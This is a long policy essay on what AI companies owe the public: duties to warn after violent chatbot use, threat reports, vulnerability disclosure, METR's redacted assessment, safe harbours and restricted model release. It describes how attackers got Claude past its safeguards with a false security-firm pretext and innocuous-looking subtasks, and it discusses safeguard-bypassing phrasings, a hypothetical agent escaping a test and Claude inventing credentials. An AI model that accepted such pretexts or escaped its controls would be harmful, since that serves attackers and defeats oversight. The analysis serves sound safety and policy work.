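The therapists had told the police, but the court still let the claim proceed that they should have warned Tarasoff or someone close to her. So telling the police may not be enough when a company knows who is in danger. California later changed its statute so that therapists can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police (Lior, 2026, *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*). Lior counts 29 states that impose a duty, 17 that only permit a warning, and four that do neither.

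### Does it apply to a chatbot company?

A therapist examines and treats a patient, while a chatbot company has a contract with its user and stores what he writes, though its staff may never have read it. In *Tarasoff*, the court dismissed the claim against the campus police, even though they had held Poddar in custody, because the parents had not shown a special relationship. OpenAI could argue that it was in the same position, since it investigated a user briefly and then ended the contact. Its argument would be stronger if no employee had looked at the account. Lior considers the Tumbler Ridge case relatively straightforward because software flagged the conversations and people then reviewed them.

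The plaintiffs may not need a special relationship. The *Tarasoff* court required one only for a duty to control another person or warn about them. People owe ordinary care to anyone their own conduct foreseeably endangers. If ChatGPT helped to plan the attack, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI's own product added to the danger, which the therapists in *Tarasoff* had not done. A woman suing OpenAI over a stalker makes a similar argument. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), she claims that the company put engagement before safety in designing GPT-4o, and so created a foreseeable risk that the model would reinforce the man's delusions.

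Her case also fits the second element better than Tumbler Ridge does. She says OpenAI failed to warn anyone named in the stalker's chats, although it had earlier deactivated his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*). If those names identified real people, OpenAI may have been able to find and warn them. At Tumbler Ridge, no public evidence shows that the attacker had chosen a target by June 2025. American prosecutors, who have charged a man with helping the attacker, allege that in January 2026 she was still discussing whether to attack a mall or her old school. OpenAI had nobody in particular to warn, but it could still have told the police, and the lack of a named victim is a better reason to do that than to stay silent.

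The third element is hardest to transfer because reviewing chats isn't an established profession. A court can ask what a competent psychologist would have done with Poddar, but there is no comparable body of practice for a moderator who reads a stranger's messages about guns. Psychiatrists told the *Tarasoff* court that even their own predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The court replied that the therapists had predicted correctly and then failed to warn. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege something similar. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) describes a claim that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the account. OpenAI could hardly defend a refusal as professional judgement if executives overruled reviewers to protect the company's image, though it would have a much better defence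 if trained reviewers had weighed the evidence and reached the wrong conclusion.

Courts haven't settled these questions. OpenAI is also being sued over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and it argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If the Tumbler Ridge cases moved to British Columbia, *Tarasoff* would not bind the court there.

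### A million false alarms

Even with a clear legal duty, a company would struggle to identify the right people to report. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and 1,000 of them are planning to kill someone this year. A detector that catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 990 planners and about a million people who are planning nothing. Only about one flagged user in 1,000 would be dangerous, because planners are so rare that even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces far more false alarms than true ones.

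Human review improves the odds that a flagged user is planning an attack. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the planners they see and clear 99% of the others. The company then decides how much evidence it needs before telling the police. Among the users not cleared, a strict test that requires signs of an imminent attack passes 30% of the planners and 2% of the others. A looser test that requires only a credible plan passes 60% of the planners and 10% of the others.

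| Stage | Planners | Other people | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the detector | 990 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Left after human review | 891 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Reported under the strict test | 267 | 200 | 57% |
| Reported under the looser test | 535 | 1,000 | 35% |

Under the strict test, more than half of the reports are right, but the police never hear about 733 of the 1,000 planners. The looser test finds twice as many planners but adds about three mistaken reports for each additional one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the police do next, because a quiet conversation at the door does much less harm than an armed raid.

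The cost of review is a weaker excuse. At ten minutes per account, a million reviews would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 100 full-time staff, which a company with a billion users can afford. Real error rates could be much better or worse than those assumed here. OpenAI could help outsiders judge by publishing how many accounts it flags, reviews and refers to police, and how often police find the referrals useful. O'Leary promised in the letter to work on transparency about referrals, but did not commit to publishing any particular figures.

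Requiring imminence creates another problem when a company also bans the user. Prosecutors say that the attacker and her alleged helper discussed preparations from November 2025, five months after the ban. OpenAI may therefore have been right in June that no attack was imminent. But by closing the account, it gave up its best chance of noticing when one became imminent, and it missed her second account. A company that considers a violent plan serious enough for a ban should at least ask an outside expert whether to refer it, even if the user hasn't mentioned a date.

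### The case against a broad duty

Privacy is the main objection. A therapist has a few dozen patients, whereas an AI company holds the private thoughts of millions of people. Lior warns that a broad duty would encourage companies to watch their users and could give governments access to sensitive information. She would limit the duty to conversations that automated systems have flagged as dangerous. This would keep the police from seeing most chats, but in the example above, staff would still read messages from a million people who had done nothing wrong. Companies should tell users plainly that staff may read their messages.

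Mistaken reports also hurt people. OpenAI told *The Globe and Mail* that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. The *Tarasoff* court considered unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. It reasoned that warning someone requires less certainty than locking someone up because it is a much milder step. But a police visit is more serious than a phone call to a potential victim. In some countries it could lead to prison for an angry joke about the president, so a company should not send the same information to every police force.

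Some people might also stop asking for help. Someone with violent thoughts may tell a chatbot what he is ashamed to tell a doctor, but he may tell nobody if he expects the police to visit. The therapists in *Tarasoff* made the same argument about confidentiality, and the court decided that protecting people from violence mattered more. The court's reasoning is strongest for a credible plan to hurt someone. If a user describes frightening thoughts but no plan, it is usually better to direct him to a crisis line or a clinician.

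The person in danger may also be the user. In a case Lior discusses, a father claims that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks before the son's suicide but did not restrict it. She suggests that adults could name an emergency contact, so that a company could call someone other than the police.

A strict duty might lead companies to stop monitoring for misuse, since they can't report what they don't see. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance, given the clear evidence that serious harm occurs. Lawmakers could make such avoidance less likely by requiring large companies to monitor for a few severe dangers and protecting those that make honest mistakes.

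These objections justify a narrow duty to warn rather than none. When human reviewers find a credible plan for serious violence, the company should tell the police and warn any known target, unless warning the target would increase the danger. It needn't report violent fiction or general anger. Independent experts could help with borderline cases, since executives have reasons to avoid both bad publicity and blame. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, Canadian officials and OpenAI discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations after the shooting.

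### Warning everyone else

Some misuse is too widespread to address by warning one victim or one police force, so AI companies publish threat reports describing how criminals and spies have used their models. A good report can help other companies recognise the same methods without revealing the identities of innocent users.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, is among the best-known reports of this kind. Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September and concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The attackers told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm and split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and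 broke into a small number. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

In the ten days after Anthropic detected the campaign, it banned accounts, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It informed the public roughly two months after detection. This order makes sense because the targets could act on a private warning immediately, while early publicity might have led the attackers to hide their tracks. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves it unclear whether Anthropic notified all 30 targeted organisations or only some.

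The public report did not name the victims or include indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as the internet addresses and files an attacker used. Security teams search their own records for these traces to find out whether the same attacker has targeted them. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the report for including none, and thought existing defences would probably detect the open-source tools involved.

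If Beaumont is right about the tools, the missing indicators would have been more useful for checking for past attacks than for blocking new ones. Without them, companies outside the 30 known targets couldn't search for the same group, and outsiders couldn't test Anthropic's account against their own evidence. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold details, since attackers who learn how a company spotted them can change their methods. But it could have shared the indicators privately with security teams and other AI companies, and said publicly that it had.

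The report was more useful as a description of the method. Another developer could learn from it to look for innocent-looking requests that together make up an attack, rather than checking each request separately. The report also acknowledged that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented login details that didn't work, which weakened the report's most alarming claim. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its announcement, which had said that the model made thousands of requests per second. The correction to thousands of requests, often several per second, makes a very large difference to a security team deciding whether its alarms could keep up.

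## What may a company keep secret?

Anthropic may have left technical traces out of its espionage report so that attackers couldn't learn to hide better. Companies may also stay silent to protect the owner of an insecure website, a user's private messages, or an expensive training method, or to avoid a lawsuit. One way to test these reasons is to ask whom publication would hurt, and for how long. A company can justify silence if publication would endanger outsiders indefinitely, but only a delay if a repair would end the danger. Its fear of embarrassment or a claim for damages doesn't outweigh the interest of people who need the information to protect themselves.

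### Information that would help attackers

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished several kinds of risk that arise from spreading true information. The genetic sequence of a deadly virus is a data hazard, because someone could use it directly. An idea can be hazardous even without details, as when physicists first realised that nuclear fission might power a bomb. Drawing attention to information that is already public can also make it more dangerous.

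If a model writes a workable method for making a virus more contagious, its developer should keep the text secret permanently. Disclosing that the model can write such a method is much less dangerous. Criminals may learn which model to try, but they get no instructions, and governments and other developers learn what to prepare for. The developer can reduce the remaining danger by strengthening its safeguards before the disclosure.

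Outsiders can't judge whether a secret is dangerous without seeing it, so a company can easily misuse danger as a reason for secrecy. An outside expert should confirm the claim. Secrecy also loses its value as others make the same discovery. If a rival will have the same capability in six months, secrecy provides at most six months to prepare, and it helps only if somebody uses that time.

### Flaws in other people's software

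Security researchers have a standard way to handle a flaw in someone else's program, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure:

1. **Private notice.** The finder tells the program's maker about the flaw, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. **Time to repair.** The maker writes a repair and distributes it while the finder stays silent.
3. **Publication.** The finder describes the flaw publicly, so that users who haven't installed the repair know they should, and other programmers can avoid the same mistake.

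Many people who find a software flaw set a deadline after which they will publish it, because a maker who faces no publicity may never fix it. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for unknown flaws, normally allows 90 days. Criminals may also find the flaw on their own, and secrecy then helps them more than it helps users.

OpenAI sets no such deadline. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) says that the company will usually publish only with the maker's consent, with exceptions such as when attackers are already using the flaw or the maker doesn't respond. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that AI will find more flaws, and more complicated ones, which may take longer to repair. A volunteer who receives 200 reports in a month needs more time than one who receives a single report. But attackers with similar models will also find flaws faster,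 which makes waiting more dangerous. A 90-day default, with extensions for makers who are working on a repair, would take account of both problems.

The policy doesn't set a time limit for the first private notice either, although that step depends only on OpenAI. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least 29 days to send one.

### The attack on HAWK

Anthropic followed the three steps in 2026 after its model Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes are used to prove that a message or website is authentic. HAWK's designers, who included researchers from the Netherlands, meant it to withstand future quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes the scheme as experimental. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review.

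According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find an attack on HAWK, with occasional guidance from a researcher who wasn't a specialist in the field. The attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's underlying mathematical structure and cuts the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to provide the intended security.

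Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June. On 28 July it published the attack with working demonstration code and announced it on the standards body's public mailing list. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

The disclosure was good, but the case was unusually easy. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so publishing the flaw put no one's messages at risk, and the designers could solve the problem by abandoning the scheme. Anthropic acknowledged that it would be harder to decide what to do about a flaw in a system already in use, and called for academics, governments and industry to help work out an answer.

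Replacing a widely used cipher can take years, because it is built into phones, bank cards and industrial machines. An attacker who has stored encrypted messages could also read them even after their owners had changed to a better cipher. The choice of whom to tell first would also matter much more. Anthropic gave advance copies of its findings to the American government and industry partners. Doing the same for a flaw in a cipher used worldwide would give one country a head start in protecting itself, and perhaps in reading everyone else's messages.

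AI also makes it harder to know when to send the first notice. In the same project, Mythos took a week to find a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. If a flaw like that affected a system in use, the finder should send the maker an early notice marked as unconfirmed.

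### When nobody can repair the flaw

Coordinated disclosure depends on a repair that eventually makes publication safe, and flaws in AI models often have no such repair. Engineers can usually correct the faulty lines of an ordinary program, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Retraining may make a dangerous response rarer without removing it.

A tester might find a phrasing that bypasses a model's safeguards on biological weapons in 30% of attempts. The developer retrains the model, and the rate falls to 2%. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts still has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The same phrasing may also work on other companies' models, including open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

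When a developer learns that a certain phrasing gets past a model's safeguard, it should promptly give the phrasing to other developers whose models may share the weakness, and tell the public by a fixed date that the safeguard is unreliable. It should keep the phrasing itself from the public, since publishing it would help attackers. The date should not depend on a complete repair, which may never come. In the meantime, the developer can block suspicious accounts, restrict the affected feature or withdraw the model.

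The developer may also have found the flaw itself. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the finder can pressure the maker by threatening to publish. When one company is both, nobody outside knows there is a deadline to enforce. A regulator or evaluator that received the first notice could take over the finder's role.

### Private messages and trade secrets

Users' privacy is a good reason to keep their names and conversations out of public reports. It doesn't justify hiding how often people misuse a model, or how they do it. It also doesn't justify hiding a break-in from the people whose data an agent accessed, since privacy is supposed to protect them.

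Trade secrets deserve some protection because companies would invest less in research if rivals could copy the results for free. A bakery can keep its recipe secret, but it still has to tell customers that its cake contains peanuts. Similarly, an AI company can hide how it trained a model to write software, but it should not hide that the model can break into a hospital's network.

This distinction is harder to apply to research speed, because evidence of how fast a company is improving its models may also show rivals how to improve theirs. Anthropic gave this as its reason for redacting most of METR's key evidence from the November 2026 assessment. According to Brinsa, the company had let METR see benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training data. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress.

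Anthropic may have made the redactions in the public interest. If faster AI research is dangerous, teaching rivals how to speed up makes the danger worse. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would redact the same passages and could give the same explanation, so readers can't infer the motive from the redactions.

The company's response to a confidential request is better evidence, because a reader who doesn't build AI models can't use the information to build them faster. On 27 November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report and requested the full version. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied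 the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Anthropic has a much weaker argument against Byrne's request. Members of Parliament don't train frontier models, so the remaining risk is that they or their staff leak the report. Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting a few members read it in a secure room without taking copies. Similarly, in the United States, Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get any public report, but thinks Congress should demand the full version.

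### Ajeya Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Six weeks before the assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that a verdict from an outside evaluator isn't enough. She points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that the companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove. She therefore wants evaluators to behave more like scientists, by gathering new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

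Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn safety methods from one another in enough detail to try them, which is hard to do in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid progress, could help set standards. And readers could judge the evaluators themselves, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

The first benefit is mostly compatible with Anthropic's reason for redaction, because the information Cotra wants rivals to learn from is mostly different from the information Anthropic wants to keep from them. Rivals could use details of how a company monitors its agents to become safer, but could use details of how it trains models faster to race. Anthropic's reason therefore gives it little excuse to withhold the safety details. An earlier METR project suggests that companies can often publish such evidence. METR's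 *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

Cotra's argument about judging the evaluators is harder to answer in the November assessment, because METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's conclusion would have been a fair substitute for evidence that pointed clearly in one direction, but another competent team might have reached a different conclusion from evidence this ambiguous. Brinsa reports that METR itself said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

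METR partly addressed the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic could go further without revealing its methods to rivals. It could let a second evaluator examine the same evidence and report whether it agreed with METR, and set a date for releasing material that would no longer help a competitor. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. Even METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which she considers close to her ideal, omitted the prompts and code METR used.

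### Who should receive what

A company can give different people different versions of the same information. This is called tiered disclosure, and one possible arrangement is the following.

| Information | The public | Regulators and lawmakers | Vetted evaluators | Rival developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | Results, with their limits | Full results | Full results and access to the model | The public results |
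| Ways around safeguards | That the weakness exists, and how serious it is | The method, if they can store it securely | The method | The method, if their models may share the weakness |
| A flaw in someone else's system | Details after the repair or deadline | Early notice if many people are at risk | Details needed to check the repair | Early notice only if they use the system |
| Training methods and research speed | Estimates, and a list of what is missing | The evidence, in confidence | The evidence | The public version |
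| An incident | What happened, with dates | The full investigation | Logs and interviews with staff | The cause and the warning signs |
| Users' conversations | Totals and patterns of misuse | Relevant messages, by lawful request or in an emergency | Samples without names | Methods of misuse, without names |

The owner of an affected system doesn't appear in the table because it should hear before any of these groups.

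Anthropic has begun to rely more heavily on independent evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see this information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. This is a good way to handle dangerous details, but the public has to rely on the evaluators whenever the company also redacts the evidence.

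A secret is more likely to leak when more people can read it. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in March and tried unsuccessfully to reach its internal data in May. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Evaluators who hold several companies' secrets will attract more such attacks, so they may need to inspect the most sensitive material on the companies' own computers.

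The government tier also depends on companies' cooperation where the law doesn't require it. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. White nevertheless wrote in the December letter that Anthropic greatly valued its work with AISI.

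### When a frank report becomes evidence

Staying silent for fear of lawsuits serves only the company, because people injured by its model may have a right to compensation. But the fear still affects what employees write down. Hoefer observes that a candid report can set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Those facts help other developers prevent the next accident, but they also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove that the company was at fault.

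Imagine an AI agent almost escapes from a test in March. An engineer writes that the firewall wouldn't stop a second attempt and that a repair would take three weeks. Managers postpone the repair, and in June another agent escapes by the same route and damages a hospital's records. In an American lawsuit, the hospital could normally demand the engineer's report before trial and use it to show that the company foresaw the accident. The company's lawyers might advise engineers to put less in writing next time, or run the investigation themselves so they could claim legal confidentiality for it.

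Candour can also help a company in court. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected Claude's July tip to the Philadelphia police only in late September, and told the police in early October. The record makes Anthropic's monitoring look poor, but it also suggests that the company didn't withhold the news for two months.

The law already makes some allowance for this problem. In American federal courts, a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, since companies might otherwise put off repairs. A safe harbour would extend similar protection to candid reports, within set limits.

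### How aviation protects people who report mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which couldn't punish them, began collecting the reports in 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use the system. NASA's analysts read each report, remove the names, warn the authorities about urgent hazards and add selected reports to a public database.

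The FAA can't use these reports to punish anyone, except for accidents and crimes, which the programme excludes. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the person sent NASA a report within ten days, didn't break the rule deliberately, and hadn't been found in violation by the FAA in the previous five years. The violation must also not reveal a lack of competence. The waiver doesn't stop injured passengers from suing.

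NASA has received about two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. This record is strong evidence that people will report mistakes to a body they trust, but weaker evidence of how many accidents the system has prevented, because airliners, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period. The reports also don't measure how common a problem is, since people choose whether to send them.

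A safe harbour for companies is riskier. The FAA runs a separate programme for airlines that disclose their own violations. In 2007, Southwest Airlines used it to report that 46 of its aircraft had missed required inspections for cracks, but kept flying them for several days with an FAA supervisor's knowledge. The airline later agreed to pay $7.5 million. If a company gets protection for admitting a danger, the company must also be required to end the danger.

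### A safe harbour for AI companies

An AI version of this legal protection could begin with near misses, where nobody outside the company has a claim to compensation. Hoefer notes that the federal guidance of October 2026 already sets up channels for reporting near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. But voluntary guidance can't bind a court, so Congress or the states would have to create the protection.

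NIST would be the closest equivalent to NASA, because it doesn't punish AI companies. But it would be harder for NIST to keep the source of a report anonymous. A pilot's report can describe a mistake that thousands of people might have made, but only a few companies train frontier models. Readers could have guessed who was involved in the Hugging Face break-in even if a report had left out OpenAI's name. An AI safe harbour would therefore have to rely more on legal protection and less on anonymity.

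The protection should cover the report and the company's analysis, but courts should still have access to the original logs. Otherwise a company could hide damaging facts by putting them in a report. The protection should not cover deliberate violations, crimes or concealment. If legislators extended it to incidents that affect outsiders, they should require the company to warn the victim first. Under that rule, OpenAI could have protected its analysis of the Medicare break-in only if it had written to Services Australia within a day or two of identifying the intrusion.

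Protection should also end if the company misses the repair date in its own report. In the firewall example, the hospital could use the engineer's frank report from March against the managers in court only because they postponed the repair past that date.

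## Who should decide who gets a dangerous capability?

A company that controls a dangerous capability decides who may use it and who may know about it. In a restricted release, the company gives only selected users access to a model because of the model's risks. When Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it also chose which banks, utilities and software makers could be first to use the model to search for weaknesses in their own systems.

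### How Anthropic chose

In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic used Mythos to look for unknown flaws in widely used software. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine. Anthropic decided not to put the model on general sale. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, lists eleven partners that got access: the cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; Apple; the network equipment maker Cisco; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

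In return, members had to use the model for defence and share lessons with one another as far as they could. Anthropic promised to publish a report within 90 days and to provide up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Anthropic explained its choices more fully when it added about 150 organisations on 2 June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare companies. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

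European authorities struggled to get access to Anthropic's model Mythos. The Decoder, a technology site, reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency held talks with Anthropic but could not test the model. The country's chief banking supervisor urged European governments to ask Anthropic or Washington for access, according to The Next Web's *Europe's finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*. Meanwhile, the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that OpenAI had offered its own new model to the European Commission. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was the first EU body in line for Mythos, in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

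The American government had much more influence. Anthropic told Platformer that it had briefed senior officials before the launch (*Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that by 17 April the administration wanted wider access for itself. Yet it soon opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The June expansion followed several weeks of work with the government, so officials already had a say in access without a licensing law.

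### The general release and the government's ban

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The vetted organisations got the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. Fable passes many questions about hacking and biology to an older, weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that this would also block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

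A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that it was difficult to make safeguards both strong and precise. Fable's safeguards gave up much of the precision, which may be the reason for the quick change, but Anthropic should have explained the change directly.

On 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone that day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also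 find.

The US government first restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 American organisations, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the ban on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

### How OpenAI's approach differed

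A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes a plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams using identity checks and objective criteria. Government agencies would be vetted the same way as businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

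OpenAI is more selective with its most dangerous tools. Since August, its Daybreak programme has had a Blue tier for everyday defence and a Red tier for authorised attacks that test a system. In an internal test described in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the general model completed 1.5% of advanced hacking requests, the same model with Blue access completed 2%, and a specialised Red model completed 95%. Individuals can't normally apply for Red. When OpenAI reviews an application, it considers the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is much harder to judge objectively than the applicant's identity.

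Anthropic has moved towards OpenAI's approach. In October it opened its most capable models to applicants through three tiers of access with published requirements (*Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Both companies now accept applications widely for ordinary defence and use more discretion in granting the highest level of access.

### Did the head start help?

The argument for restricted release is that it gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers can use the model to find them. An attacker can use a newly found flaw at once, but a defender has to write a repair, test it and get people to install it. Suppose a model can find 100 serious flaws in a hospital records program, and the program's maker can repair five a week. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can search for all 100, but if the maker gets it twelve weeks early, only 40 are still unrepaired when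 attackers get it. The argument works only if defenders use the time, attackers don't get a similar model too soon, and nobody leaks access.

Defenders used the time to search for flaws. By 22 May, partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Anthropic's progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

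Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly. Volunteers maintain many of these programs, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Of 530 serious flaws reported by 22 May, 75 had been repaired. Anthropic pointed out that many reports were recent and that it may have missed unannounced repairs. But in September, VulnCheck, a security company, found only slow progress in Anthropic's public records, which listed 202 flaws of all severities as fixed and 2,096 as reported but not confirmed as fixed. At that pace of about 40 repairs a month, clearing the backlog would take more than four years.

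Better access to models may not solve this problem. In three weeks, companies using a less capable, publicly available Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this went faster than the open-source patching largely because the companies were fixing their own code. The two sets of flaws may not be comparable in number or severity, but the contrast suggests that many open-source projects needed programmers more than access to Mythos. In August, Anthropic added $35 million in credits for open-source security, which could help maintainers automate some of the work.

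The security expert Bruce Schneier criticised Anthropic for withholding details and, in effect, saying "trust us". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also questioned why so few flaws had been patched. Anthropic had to keep unrepaired flaws secret, but it could safely have published how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws had been fixed. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much protection the programme provided.

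Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was short. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that within a month of the launch, British testers found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos in a simulated attack on a company. But a rival model doesn't immediately help attackers if its safeguards work. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an attack on a known flaw, while the version for verified defenders wrote it.

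The lead over unrestricted models matters more. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. Open-weight models trailed by roughly that long on hacking tasks in 2025. Six months is enough to repair a flaw reported in April, but far too little to clear the open-source backlog at its September pace.

Unauthorised users gained access to Mythos through private channels soon after the launch, according to The Next Web, which described the breach as small. This is much less serious than a theft of the model's weights, because Anthropic can close an account that outsiders are using. But the risk of a breach grows with the number of organisations given access. If each had an independent 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be about 40% with 50 organisations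 and 87% with 200.

Once Fable went on sale, a way around its safeguards could have much the same effect as a leak. Testers spent thousands of hours without finding one that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks, but Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually. The head start helped makers who could repair their own software quickly. Its value to everyone else depends on repairs, most of which had not been made by September.

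### Who benefits from the selection?

Even when a head start works, a private company still decides who gets protection. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A bank that missed out couldn't vote against the decision or appeal to anyone independent, so Seth Lazar's demand that the powerful justify their decisions applies here. Anthropic can fairly reply that somebody had to choose quickly and no public body was ready to do it. That defence is stronger for the first selection than for one made months later.

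Anthropic also has a conflict of interest in choosing partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and Anthropic had recently made deals for computing capacity with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. These companies also make software that billions of people use, so an impartial judge might have picked most of them anyway. Anthropic could show that it favoured need over business ties by publishing how many organisations applied, which kinds it refused and why.

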